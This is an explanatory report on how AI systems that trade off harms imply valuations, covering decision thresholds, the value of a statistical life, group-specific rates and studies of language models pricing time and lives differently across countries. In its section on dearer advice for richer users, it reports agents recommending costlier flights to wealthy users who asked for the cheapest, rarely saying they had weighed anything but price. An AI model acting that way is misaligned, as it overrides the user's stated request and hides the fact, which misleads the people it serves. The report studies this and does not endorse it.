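# Uniform, group-specific and equity-weighted valuations in AI systems that trade off harms

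## What does it mean for an AI system to put a value on harm?

Public agencies, hospitals and companies use AI systems to make or recommend decisions in which reducing one harm increases another. A benefits office can pay people sooner if it accepts more mistakes, and a safety device prevents some deaths but costs money. A valuation is the rate at which a decision-maker exchanges one harm for another, or a harm for money. People disagree about what these rates should be, and some of the disagreement corresponds to differences in income, experience and other traits that members of a group share. Whoever deploys such a system must therefore decide whose rate it applies, and to whom. Much of the vocabulary comes from economists and regulators, who have argued about a version of this problem for decades, mostly over the risk of death.

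### A benefits system with two settings

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked people in the United States and Britain to choose between two ways of deciding welfare claims. Public servants would take eight weeks, while an AI system would be faster but would wrongly refuse more people who qualify. In the first American study, the AI saved one to six weeks and made 5 to 30 per cent more wrongful refusals than public servants did. On average, respondents were willing to accept a loss of 2.4 percentage points of accuracy for each week saved, though current claimants were warier of the AI than everyone else.

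Now suppose the agency can run the AI at a fast setting or a careful one. The fast setting saves one more week per claim but wrongly refuses 2 more of every 100 eligible claimants. Over 1,000 eligible claimants, it saves roughly 1,000 weeks of waiting and adds 20 wrongful refusals, or 50 weeks saved per extra refusal. An agency that picks the fast setting acts as if one wrongful refusal were no worse than 50 weeks of waiting spread across other people, and one that picks the careful setting acts as if a refusal were at least that bad. Adding settings in between would only narrow the range of values that a choice implies, and an agency that keeps the vendor's default has accepted a rate too. The survey average is about 42 weeks per refusal (reading one point as one extra refusal per hundred eligible claimants), so the average respondent would narrowly prefer the fast setting.

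Agencies already face this choice. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reports that staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs say a tool meant to speed up claims makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. A 2022 law required the department to plan for decisions that are both faster and more accurate, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony to Congress from the Government Accountability Office. A requirement to improve both gives no guidance on what to do when improving one worsens the other.

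The same department also runs an automated system for survivors' death benefits, with a very different implied rate. The system can grant a claim that meets all the rules without human involvement, and it passes any claim it cannot grant to staff. No survivor is refused by the software alone, even if the wait for a human is long, but some mistaken grants go through. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) put improper payments at $2.7 million or more over a year, from about 8,100 automated decisions. The routing rule implies a range for how many dollars of mistaken payment the department would accept to avoid one wrongful refusal, even if nobody there ever wrote one down.

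### Thresholds and rates

Many AI systems produce a probability, and the operator sets the threshold at which the system acts on it. That threshold can be calculated from how bad each kind of error is judged to be relative to the other, and vice versa. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) uses a cancer example in which a false positive is a patient who goes through unnecessary chemotherapy, and a false negative is a patient whose cancer goes untreated. If a false negative is four times as bad, the doctor should be willing to accept four false positives to avoid one false negative.

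We can also work backwards from a person's behaviour to the rate at which they trade off harms. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (2008) describes a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20 per cent or more, but not below that. At exactly 20 per cent he is indifferent, so for him an 80 per cent chance of a needless biopsy is as bad as a 20 per cent chance of a missed cancer, and a missed cancer is four times as bad as a needless biopsy. For any threshold *t*, the ratio of the harm of a missed cancer to the harm of a needless biopsy is (1 − *t*)/*t*.

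Few developers state their rate openly. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, do so for donated kidneys. Nearly 30 per cent of the kidneys that US surgeons recovered from deceased donors in 2023 never reached a patient, largely because offering them down the waiting list in order takes too long. Their system flags kidneys that should skip the order. Let *p* be the probability that a patient accepts the kidney within the first 100 offers. Keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the queue, where it may spoil, costs 1. Needlessly bypassing the people at the top of the list costs β. The expected costs are then:

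- keep the kidney in sequence: 1 − *p*
- send it out of sequence: β*p*

The two are equal at *p* = 1/(1 + β), and below that point the kidney should skip the queue. Pollack and colleagues set β at 0.5, which makes saving an organ worth twice as much as keeping the order and puts the threshold at two thirds. With β at 1 the threshold would fall to one half, and kidneys with a probability between one half and two thirds would stay in the queue, even though the medical evidence had not changed. Leaving aside the poorest-quality organs, their most accurate model at β = 0.5 flagged 3,300 of the 4,944 hard-to-place kidneys in the test data, along with 1,870 of the 13,612 that would have been accepted early. A surgeon who thinks 1,870 is too many could argue for a higher β, which would lower the threshold.

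The rate implied by a decision threshold is the one the system applies, but it may differ from the rate anyone believes in. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) calls decision thresholds value-laden because they reflect how the decision-maker weighs the possible outcomes. It also allows that a decision-maker may be risk-averse or may care about what people deserve. The implied rate combines all these considerations.

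Language models have no visible threshold, but their choices also imply trade-off rates. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models act as travel assistants and inferred from their choices how much of a customer's money they would spend on particular features.

### Willingness to pay and the value of a statistical life

An elicited preference is a person's trade-off as a researcher measures it. The researcher can ask directly in a survey, present pairs of options in a choice experiment, or observe behavior, such as who buys smoke detectors or how much extra pay workers get in dangerous jobs.

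When harm is traded off against money, the usual measure is willingness to pay, the most a person would give up for a benefit. Its counterpart, willingness to accept, is the least a person would take to put up with a harm. Willingness to pay depends on income as well as preferences. Someone who earns $40,000 a year may fear death as much as someone who earns $120,000 and still offer less to avoid it, because rent and other necessities take up more of their income.

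The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the sum a population would pay for small cuts in the risk of death that together prevent one expected death. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* (2010) gives the standard arithmetic. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, and each would pay $50 on average to remove it. Removing it prevents one death among them on average, and together they would pay:

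$50 × 100,000 = $5 million

The same figure comes from dividing one person's payment by the change in that person's risk, $50 ÷ (1/100,000).

The term "value of a statistical life" (VSL) misleads people. Someone who would pay $50 to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 risk of death has not agreed to die for $5 million, and the figure has no bearing on what anyone should spend to rescue a known person from certain death. In *Mortality Risk Valuation*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) likens the term to a mugger's demand for "your money or your life" because of the impression it gives. The agency has proposed using dollars per "micro-risk", a one-in-a-million chance of dying, which it hopes people will misread less often. A VSL of $5 million is $5 per micro-risk.

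### Whose preferences, and whose harm

People arguing about AI and group differences often treat whose preferences set the rate and whose harm the rate applies to as one question. The answers can vary independently. A benefits agency could survey only claimants and apply their rate to every case. It could survey the whole public and apply the public's rate to claimants. Or it could ask the public how much worse a wrongful refusal is for a single parent with no savings than for someone with savings, and use the public's preferences to set a different rate for each.

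The EPA's (2024) guidelines for economic analysis say that the value of a statistical life (VSL) should ideally be estimated from the people a policy affects and fit the kind of risk they face. For a toxic waste site in a suburb, it would ideally be based on what the exposed residents would pay to lower their own cancer risk. In practice, the agency uses one central figure for nearly everyone, $10.7 million in 2022 dollars.

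It can be hard to tell from totals who is harmed. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, found that within a year of Indiana automating its welfare system, enrolment fell by 15 per cent in food aid, 24 per cent in cash aid and 4 per cent in Medicaid. Among existing recipients, the needier tended to lose their benefits, while among new applicants the less needy tended to be kept out. Assigning the same value to every lost benefit would treat these losses as equal.

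The trade-offs people make about their own risks can differ from their moral views about risks to others. A motorcyclist may accept a high risk of death for the pleasure of riding and still think it wrong for a city to impose that risk on pedestrians. In health economics, Dolan, Olsen and colleagues (2002) distinguished six perspectives in *An inquiry into the different perspectives that can be used*. A survey can ask people about themselves, about others, or about a group that includes them, and it can ask each question before or after they know that they need the treatment. They argued that the right perspective depends on ethical considerations and on the policy at hand, so more data alone will not determine it. Tsuchiya and Watson (2017), in *Re-Thinking ‘The Different Perspectives That can be Used When Eliciting Preferences’*, reworked the scheme by asking separately who uses a treatment,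 who pays for it and who assesses its value.

It is less clear how much the perspective changes the numbers. The EPA notes that people are often willing to pay more for a risk reduction that protects others as well as themselves. But in *Using discrete choice experiments (DCEs) to compare social and personal preferences*, Wickramasekera et al. (2025) wrote that they knew of no earlier study that had used near-identical questions to compare personal and social preferences for health and well-being.

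The two kinds of question are easily mixed, as in the benefits survey. Dong and colleagues told some participants "You are applying for a social benefit" and others that someone else in their city was applying. When answering from their own perspective, claimants were thinking about their own claim and non-claimants about a stranger's. The gap between the groups may come partly from who the respondents are and partly from whose claim they had in mind.

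### Pooled, group-specific and equity-weighted rates

A pooled valuation applies one rate to everyone, usually the population average. When the harm is death, that rate is a uniform value of a statistical life (VSL).

A group-specific valuation is a separate rate for each demographic group, taken from that group's own preferences.

An equity-weighted valuation starts from a uniform or group-specific valuation and multiplies gains and losses by a larger number when they fall on worse-off people. It can therefore differ between groups even if their members agree about everything.

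A fourth possibility is to ask each individual. The doctor of the man with the 20 per cent threshold for a biopsy can use that man's own rate, whatever other men of his age or income would choose. This works when a decision affects one person and there is time to ask, but not for a pollution filter that protects a whole town at once. For harms priced in money, a person's answer also still reflects their income.

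### Two groups and a $9 safety measure

In an invented example, an AI system must decide whether to adopt a safety measure that costs $9 a person and cuts each person's risk of death by one in a million. The measure would cover two groups of equal size that differ in income and in what they would pay for safety. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is $6 million in the poorer group and $18 million in the richer one. Multiplying each VSL by the change in risk shows that the measure is worth $6 to each member of the poorer group and $18 to each member of the richer one.

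| | Poorer group | Richer group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $40,000 | $120,000 | $80,000 |
| VSL | $6 million | $18 million | $12 million |
| Value of the measure, per person | $6 | $18 | $12 |
| Cost of the measure, per person | $9 | $9 | $9 |

Unless stated otherwise, the people whom the measure protects also pay for it, through a price or a tax.

The gap between the two VSLs depends on how much the VSL is assumed to rise with income. The income elasticity of the VSL is the percentage by which it rises when income rises by one per cent. Here the richer group has three times the income and three times the VSL, so the elasticity is 1.0. This is the highest of the three values (0.08, 0.40 and 1.0) that the EPA has used to adjust its figures for income growth over time. At 0.40, the richer group's VSL would be about $9.3 million, and its members would value the measure at $9.30,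 barely more than it costs. At 0.08, they would value it at about $6.55, and it would cost more than it is worth to either group.

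## How much do groups differ in the way they weigh harms?

In most surveys of how people weigh harms, the average difference between groups is small compared with the disagreement within them. Harm priced in money is the big exception, because people's rates vary widely with income. The closest thing to a direct test on an AI system is the benefits survey by Dong and colleagues, which consisted of three experiments with a total of 3,249 people.

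### Welfare claimants and everyone else

The average of 2.4 points of accuracy per week saved comes from a study of 987 Americans who matched the population on age, sex and ethnicity. About a fifth were claiming benefits. Each participant rated 36 combinations of speed and error on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Claimants' ratings were on average 5.9 points lower than non-claimants'. The gap ranged from 0.3 to 12.8 points depending on the combination, and was widest when the AI was only a little faster and a little less accurate.

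About half the participants answered for themselves, and the rest tried to answer as a member of the other group would. Neither group guessed well. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' acceptance of the AI by 6.4 points, and claimants underestimated non-claimants' acceptance by 4.8 points. Only 95 claimants guessed, so the difference between the two errors could easily be due to chance.

A British study of 1,462 people tested the guessing more fairly. About 48 per cent of the sample received Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, and participants earned 3p for each guess within 5 points of the other group's true average. This time public servants took four weeks, and the AI saved up to three of them. Claimants were again less favourable towards the AI than non-claimants, by 5.7 points. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were only 0.9 points too low, which is within chance, while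 non-claimants' guesses about claimants were still 4.2 points too high. Non-claimants who had claimed other benefits, knew a claimant or expected to become one were not detectably more accurate. This is a problem for an agency that hopes to learn what claimants want by asking sympathetic outsiders. Telling participants that claimants could appeal to a human made no detectable difference to either group's trade-offs.

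Both of these studies compare an AI with a person, and groups that differ in their aversion to AI don't necessarily differ in how they weigh harms. A claimant who dislikes being judged by software would give lower ratings throughout, yet might trade off weeks against refusals at the same rate as everyone else.

The remaining experiment, with 800 Americans, half of them claimants, gets closer to the rate itself. Participants chose 30 times between two AI systems, with no human option. The systems cut a 40-day wait by up to 50 per cent and raised a 30 per cent rate of wrongful refusal by up to half. From the choices, Dong and colleagues estimated how much each feature changed the chance that a participant picked a system:

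| Change in the system | Claimants | Non-claimants |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent faster | +11 points | +19 points |
| 50 per cent more wrongful refusals | −58 points | −64 points |

Claimants accept fewer errors than non-claimants for each week saved because they value the time less. Over all the levels tested, they gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, and they gave errors 9 per cent less weight. For each 1 per cent cut in the wait, non-claimants would tolerate about 0.3 per cent more errors and claimants about 0.2 per cent more. Claimants are warier of AI, but these choices don't suggest that they fear wrongful refusals more than non-claimants do.

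It is unclear why it is worth less. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about things the experiment left out. Careless answering would also shrink the weights, but it should shrink both by roughly the same proportion, so it can't be the whole explanation. The experiment also makes the finding that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand claimants less certain. Claimants underestimated how much errors matter to non-claimants by 8.0 points, and non-claimants misjudged how much speed matters to claimants by about the same amount (8.2 points).

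### What a group label predicts about a person

In the British study, when the AI was as fast and accurate as public servants, the average rating was 45.4, with a standard deviation of 28.7 points. The gap between claimants and non-claimants, averaged over all combinations, was 5.7 points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation.

If the ratings follow a bell curve with that spread in two groups of equal size, a randomly chosen non-claimant would favour the AI more than a randomly chosen claimant about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups were identical. Claimant status would account for about 1 per cent of the variance in ratings. Guessing the overall average for everyone would typically miss a person's rating by 28.7 points, and guessing the average for their group would miss by about 28.6.

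These figures probably understate the label's value somewhat, because the standard deviation comes from a single question and some of that spread is noise. The same person might answer differently on another day. But even if noise made up half the variance, claimant status would account for only about 2 per cent of the rest. Dong and colleagues also looked for clusters of people with distinct ways of trading speed against accuracy, but no number of clusters fitted clearly better than the others.

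The group label predicts averages much better than it predicts individual preferences. Across 10,000 claimants, individual differences mostly cancel out and the 5.7-point gap remains. The gap can therefore matter when an agency picks one setting for a whole benefits programme, even though it is nearly useless for guessing what the next applicant wants.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), an older and much larger survey by Awad, Dsouza, Bonnefon, Rahwan and colleagues, found a similar pattern. It collected about 40 million online decisions about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Countries fell into three broad clusters. One, made up largely of East Asian and Muslim-majority countries, showed a weaker preference for sparing the young over the old. Respondents' own age, sex, income and politics had only small effects. The respondents were volunteers, though, and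 did not represent their countries.

### Who finds a request harmful?

With language models, people also disagree about which requests are harmful at all. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans rate 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). They chose mostly borderline requests. Raters were split on one that asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

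The content of a request affected ratings far more than who was rating it. Features of the requests explained 27 per cent of the variance in ratings, while raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3 per cent, or 6.9 per cent once the model allowed traits to combine. Raters gave higher scores to requests that touched on harm to children, self-harm or crime, and lower scores to those that involved psychological or social harm. People who had experienced more abuse online or used social media more saw more harm, while more educated, male and liberal raters saw less. Race, income, religion and sexual orientation did not predict ratings by themselves, although race, sexual orientation and politics slightly changed how much weight raters gave to harm to children.

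The 2.3 per cent figure may be too low, because most of the variation lies between requests and, as Li and colleagues point out, traits could therefore never have explained a large share. But the trait effects behind the figure are also less certain than they look. The evidence about education or politics comes from 100 people, however many ratings each gave. The model that tested traits allowed for differences between requests but not for each rater's general tendency to score high or low, so it treated one person's 150 ratings as largely separate pieces of evidence.

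A rater's own past answers were more informative. When GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, was given 100 of a person's ratings, its predictions for the other 50 requests were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 when it was given only the average rater's scores.

Harm ratings also don't measure how people trade one harm off against another. Two people who both rate a request's harm at 60 may disagree about whether refusing it would be worse than answering it. Most safety tests for AI don't even record degrees of harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of these tests in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled justification for the levels.

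### Income and the value of a statistical life

The gaps are much wider when people trade risk for money. *Promoting Equity through Equitable Risk Tradeoffs* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2023) reports VSL estimates based on the extra pay that US workers get for dangerous jobs. The VSL was $5.5 million at the 10th percentile of the wage distribution, $12.0 million at the median and $34.8 million at the 90th percentile.

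Estimates of how steeply the VSL rises with income vary a lot. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* pools 3,870 estimates from 276 studies in 49 countries. Its income elasticities range from 0.5 to 1.5, with most at 1 or slightly above. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) uses only labour-market studies and finds elasticities of 0.5 to 0.7 for the United States and just above 1 elsewhere. For an AI system that serves one rich country, the American range is probably the better guide, since the OECD's estimates rest mostly on comparisons between countries. For high-income countries alone, the OECD's estimates range from −0.6 to 1.5.

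The difference is large enough to change decisions. In the example of the $9 safety measure, an elasticity of 0.5 would put the richer group's VSL at about $10.4 million, and the measure would be worth $8.20 to the average person, less than it costs. With an elasticity of 0.7, the richer group's VSL would be about $12.9 million and the average benefit would be about $9.50, more than the measure costs.

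Researchers disagree partly because they define income differently. In *Heterogeneity in the Value of Life* (2014), Aldy and Smyth used US data on pay and survival to simulate the working lives, savings and deaths of 10,000 people at a time. According to their summary on VoxEU, the income elasticity for the same simulated people was 1.7 when income meant the wage and 0.6 when it meant total earnings.

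### Race, sex and age

Kniesner and Viscusi also give figures by race and sex, in millions of 2021 dollars:

| Workers | 10th percentile of earnings | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5.4 | 10.2 | 23.3 |
| Men | 6.2 | 12.1 | 29.9 |
| Black | 5.2 | 8.9 | 20.2 |
| Hispanic | 5.1 | 8.8 | 20.5 |
| White | 5.9 | 11.3 | 27.4 |
| Asian | 6.5 | 15.2 | 36.0 |

Kniesner and Viscusi calculated the figures in this table by scaling an average VSL of $11 million by each group's earnings, with an elasticity of 1.0. The figures therefore show what differences in pay would imply if every group cared equally about safety, but they don't measure whether the groups do. The spread within groups is much larger than the gaps between them. The median VSL for White workers is 27 per cent above the median for Black workers, while the VSL of a Black worker at the 90th percentile is nearly four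 times that of a Black worker at the 10th.

Researchers can also estimate a VSL for each group directly from its members' wages, but the results are hard to interpret. Viscusi (2003), in *Racial Differences in Labor Market Values of a Statistical Life*, found that Black workers faced somewhat higher risks of death at work than White workers and received less extra pay for them, which gives a lower VSL. Viscusi (2011), in *Policy Challenges of the Heterogeneity of the Value of Statistical Life*, suggests that employers offer Black workers and Mexican immigrants worse terms, which is a more plausible explanation than Black workers minding the risk less. Suppose one worker can get $600 a year for taking on a risk and another can get only $300 for the same risk. If both take the job, the difference in their pay reflects their options more than how much they fear dying. Some estimates of the VSL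 for Mexican immigrants are zero, which is implausible as a measure of how much they value staying alive.

The simulation by Aldy and Smyth also suggests that pay explains most of the racial gap in the value of a statistical life (VSL). At its peak, the simulated VSL for White people was nearly double that for Black people, and giving the simulated Black population White survival rates closed less than a tenth of the gap. This result depends on the model's assumption that race affects only pay and survival.

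For sex, even the direction of the difference is uncertain. The simulation put women's VSL at 0.87 of men's over their working years. An earlier wage study that Kniesner and Viscusi cite found a higher VSL for blue-collar women ($8.5 million) than for blue-collar men ($7.0 million). In the OECD's data, studies that sampled only men or only women did not produce values significantly different from the rest.

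Age shows a clearer pattern among workers. *A Tale of the Tails* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2024) puts their VSL at $6.1 million at age 18, $14.3 million at 46 and $9.4 million at 62, roughly following income over a career. But the paper also describes a survey about asthma treatments in which adults' VSL peaked at 66, and the OECD cites French wage data in which VSL fell with age.

### Why wages and surveys disagree

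Viscusi and Masterman prefer wage data because workers make real choices, while nobody has to pay the sum they name in a survey. Survey answers also vary too little with the size of the risk. Someone might offer $50 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death and only $60 to remove a risk twice as large. The first answer implies a VSL of $5 million and the second $3 million, although for risks this small the two should be about equal. The OECD found in its survey data that the VSL fell as the risk reduction grew.

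Wage data have different problems. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, objects that the theory assumes full employment, with no worker preferring another job that they could do. In practice, many people take a dangerous job because they can't find a safer one. Workers who mind danger less are also more likely to take dangerous jobs, and the data exclude people who don't work. Researchers and journals tend to leave out estimates that look implausibly low, which biases the published estimates upward.

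No method always gives higher values, so analysts can't apply one standard correction. In the OECD's recent data, surveys that ask people directly what they would pay give a VSL roughly $2 million lower than wage studies do, while choice experiments give about the same. But in Canada, a review that the OECD cites found that surveys gave values about twice as high as studies of actual behaviour. Surveys also gave a higher income elasticity (1.33 to 1.45) than studies of behaviour did (0.71 to 1.35), so the choice of method changes the estimated gap between rich and poor as well as the average.

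### Small samples, question wording and overlapping groups

Samples shrink quickly as groups become more specific. In the representative US study by Dong and colleagues, 95 claimants tried to predict non-claimants' answers, and their average error had a 95 per cent confidence interval of about ±4.4 points. If Black participants made up the same share of those claimants as of the whole sample, there were about 11 of them. An estimate for 11 people would have a margin of roughly ±13 points, more than twice the gap between claimants and non-claimants.

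The wording of a question can matter as much as who answers it. Americans accepted 2.4 points of extra error per week saved and Britons accepted 5, but the Americans were asked about an eight-week wait and the Britons about a four-week one. Both groups accepted about 0.2 points for each 1 per cent of the wait saved, as did participants in the experiment with pairs of AI systems. People may have been responding to the proportion of the wait saved, in which case a rate per week depends on the length of the wait described.

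The percentages for errors are ambiguous too. In the experiment with pairs of AI systems, Dong and colleagues explained that "10% higher" meant a rise from 30 to 33 wrongful refusals per hundred. If participants in the representative US study read "more false rejections" in the same way and assumed the same starting rate, then 2.4 per cent more meant only 0.72 extra refusals per hundred, and the average respondent would want about 139 weeks saved per wrongful refusal. If they took it to mean 2.4 extra refusals per hundred, the figure is 42 weeks. An agency whose fast setting saves 50 weeks per extra wrongful refusal would choose the careful setting on the first reading and the fast one on the second.

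Answers also change over time. The OECD's *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates* describes a Czech survey about cancer risk in which the VSL rose by 41 per cent between 2014 and 2019. The researchers attributed the rise to higher incomes and less dread of cancer. A group's rate can therefore go out of date within a few years, even if the group's membership stays the same.

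Finally, everyone belongs to several groups. In the sample that Li and colleagues used, conservatives were more religious and older people had higher incomes, so an apparent effect of politics or age may be partly due to religiosity or income. *Estimating the value of gender and race-specific job injury risk*, which uses US data from 2012 to 2015, found that unionised men received the most extra pay for the risk of non-fatal injury, followed by Hispanic union members and then Black women. A Black woman in a union could have one rate as a woman, another as a Black worker and a third as a union member. A single rate for Black women in unions would come from a much smaller sample, and the study found that extra pay for injury risk was hard to estimate even in some of the subsamples defined by race or sex.

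## Do today's AI models already value people differently?

Some AI models already value people differently, though nobody seems to have chosen the values they assign. Language models put a higher price on an hour of a European's time than on an hour of an African's, and many recommend more expensive products to users who seem rich. When researchers force models to choose between lives in different countries, some models' choices imply that a life in one country is worth much more than a life in another. But these relative values vary with the question, the task and the model, and it is much less clear that they affect what models do in use.

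### An hour's wait in 193 countries

He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, asked five language models whether a user should accept money in return for a one-hour delay to an appointment. They changed only the user's country, and covered all 193 member states of the United Nations. The offers ran from $1 to $25. For each country they fitted a curve to the answers to find the payment at which the model switched from no to yes, which amounts to the model's estimate of that user's willingness to accept. They did this with three wordings of the question and averaged the results:

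| Model | Africa | Europe | Variation between countries explained by mean income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.10 | $20.70 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $2.30 | $6.60 | 82% |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.10 | $6.30 | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $4.60 | $8.80 | 39% |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.50 | $18.50 | 24% |
| Average | $7.50 | $12.20 | |

The averages for the other continents fell between $8.70 and $9.30. An assistant that used these figures to bargain would settle for less if its user lived in Africa.

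DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 seem to value an hour of a person's time roughly by what people in that country earn. Many economists do something similar when they value time by the wages a person could have earned. Income explains much less of the variation in the other three models' figures, and it's hard to say what those figures track. A survey measure of how patient each country's people are explained less than 30 per cent of the variation for every model.

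The sizes of the gaps are rough. GLM-5.2's African figure is just above the lowest offer, so its true switching point for many African countries may be below $1, which would make the real gap wider than the table shows. Mistral Large 3 reached the $25 maximum for all 193 countries under one of the three wordings, which pulls its African and European averages together. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the same for most countries. The offers were all in US dollars, which buy more in poorer countries. Europe still came first for all five models, which is unlikely to be an accident of wording.

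### Dearer advice for richer users

An assistant can also work out how rich a user is and adjust its advice. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran about 325,000 trials in which 13 models acted as personal agents and recommended flights, health insurance or doctoral programmes in computer science. They invented 32 users, all called Alex, who differed in wealth, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The users made identical requests, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", and every agent chose from the same 200 options at the same prices.

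Eight of the 13 models recommended dearer options to wealthy users in every domain where their results were usable. The gaps between wealthy and poor users, for some of the models, were:

| Model | Flight | Health insurance, per month | Doctoral programme, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | not usable |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
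| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

For flights and insurance, most of the price gap between rich and poor users came from agents recommending more expensive options to the rich. Compared with an agent given no information about the user, agents recommended flights that cost $85 more when the user was rich and $51 less when the user was poor. For insurance, the figures were $172 more and $14 less.

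These gaps show that the agents traded money against comfort or protection at a different rate for each group. In insurance, this has consequences for harm, since wealthier users tended to get plans with lower deductibles (the part of a bill that the patient pays first) and broader cover. The gaps don't show that anyone was worse off, however. A rich traveller may well want the better seat, and Priyanshu and colleagues did not measure whether users would have been happier with something else.

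Recommending different flights to wealthy and poor users is harder to defend when they have asked for the cheapest one. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. The gap was only $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. The agents rarely mentioned that they had weighed anything besides price. Setting a limit in dollars worked better than asking for the cheapest flight. It brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, although not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

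Hiding the user's finances mostly closed the gaps. On flights, gaps of $92 to $198 fell to between −$1 and $17. Hiding other attributes did not close the gaps and sometimes widened them. When Priyanshu and colleagues blocked information about employment, the insurance gap grew from $122 to $171 a month for GPT-5.5 and from $284 to $317 for Claude Opus 4.8, probably because the models relied more on the financial information that remained.

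Agents could also infer wealth from a proxy, a variable that reveals group membership without naming it. When agents had no profile but could read the user's whole inbox, the gap on flights was still about a third of its former size on average. Reading less email could widen the gap. Claude Opus 4.8's was $248 after two emails and $59 after the full inbox. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, and when limited to two emails it opened the two financial ones in 97 per cent of trials. An operator who deletes the income field but leaves the inbox open therefore removes only part of the problem.

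The invented users were all either rich or in financial trouble, so gaps among real customers may well be smaller. The behaviour also isn't inevitable, since GPT-5-nano looked up the financial information but hardly used it when choosing flights.

### How to infer an exchange rate between lives

A model may well say no if asked directly whether an American life is worth less than a Japanese one. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues therefore inferred exchange rates from many small choices in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They showed a model two outcomes, such as different numbers of people saved in two countries, asked which "implied state of the world" it preferred, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

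The next step turns choices into scores. Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more often the model picks that outcome over others, with some random variation to allow for inconsistent answers. For each country they then fitted a curve that relates utility to the number of lives *N*:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

The slope *a* measures how much the model's choices respond to numbers, and *b* measures how much it favours that country at any given number. To find the exchange rate, one looks for the numbers of lives in two countries that have the same utility. If both countries have the same slope, one life in country 1 is worth this many lives in country 2:

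e^((*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*)

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued one Japanese life at about ten American lives. Nigerian lives ranked highest on the same chart, at roughly 20 American lives each.

The formula makes these rates very sensitive to the slope. Suppose *b* is 0.7 higher for Japan than for the United States. One Japanese life is then worth about two American lives if the slope is 1, but about ten if the slope is 0.3. A model that barely distinguishes saving 10 people from saving 100 has a small slope, so even mild preferences between countries produce huge exchange rates. Such a rate correctly describes the model's choices in the test, but it doesn't mean the model would readily let nine people die to save one.

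The question is also worded in terms of states of the world, which is a problem because news that many people in a poor country have survived a terminal illness may suggest better hospitals there. A model could prefer that world without valuing the patients' lives more.

### Do the rates hold up?

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared GPT-4o's answers to questions about lives in 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no middle option, its answers favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" for every pair.

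That result is less decisive than it looks. Other tests of social bias, in *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), found that adding a neutral option rarely moved a model's preferences by more than 5 percentage points, and that when models did commit to an answer they leaned the same way as before. "No preference" may simply be what a model has learned to say about nationality. And some decisions have no neutral option. If two people need the last bed, a system that recommends one of them has to break the tie somehow, and the forced choice is then the more relevant test. (Tossing a coin would also treat them equally, but the forced-choice prompt did not offer that.)

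How a model values outcomes also depends on the task in which it is asked to choose. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairwise choices, either on their own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason before they answered. The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed, so the models still preferred saving a life to receiving money. But 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts, and lives in different regions were among the least stable. Exchange rates differed between contexts by a factor of 2.47 for the typical pair of outcomes, and by a factor of 1.89 for money and a human life.

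Some individual reversals are strange. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did not do this for any region in the bare question, the news article or the Reddit post.

Trhlik and colleagues took ratios of utility scores, whereas Mazeika and colleagues converted utilities back into numbers of lives, so we can't infer from the factor of 2.47 how far a ten-to-one rate between lives would move. Still, the factor shows that a rate measured with a bare question is a poor guide to the rate in a particular job. Of the contexts tested, only Reddit produced rankings that differed more from the rest than the bare question's did.

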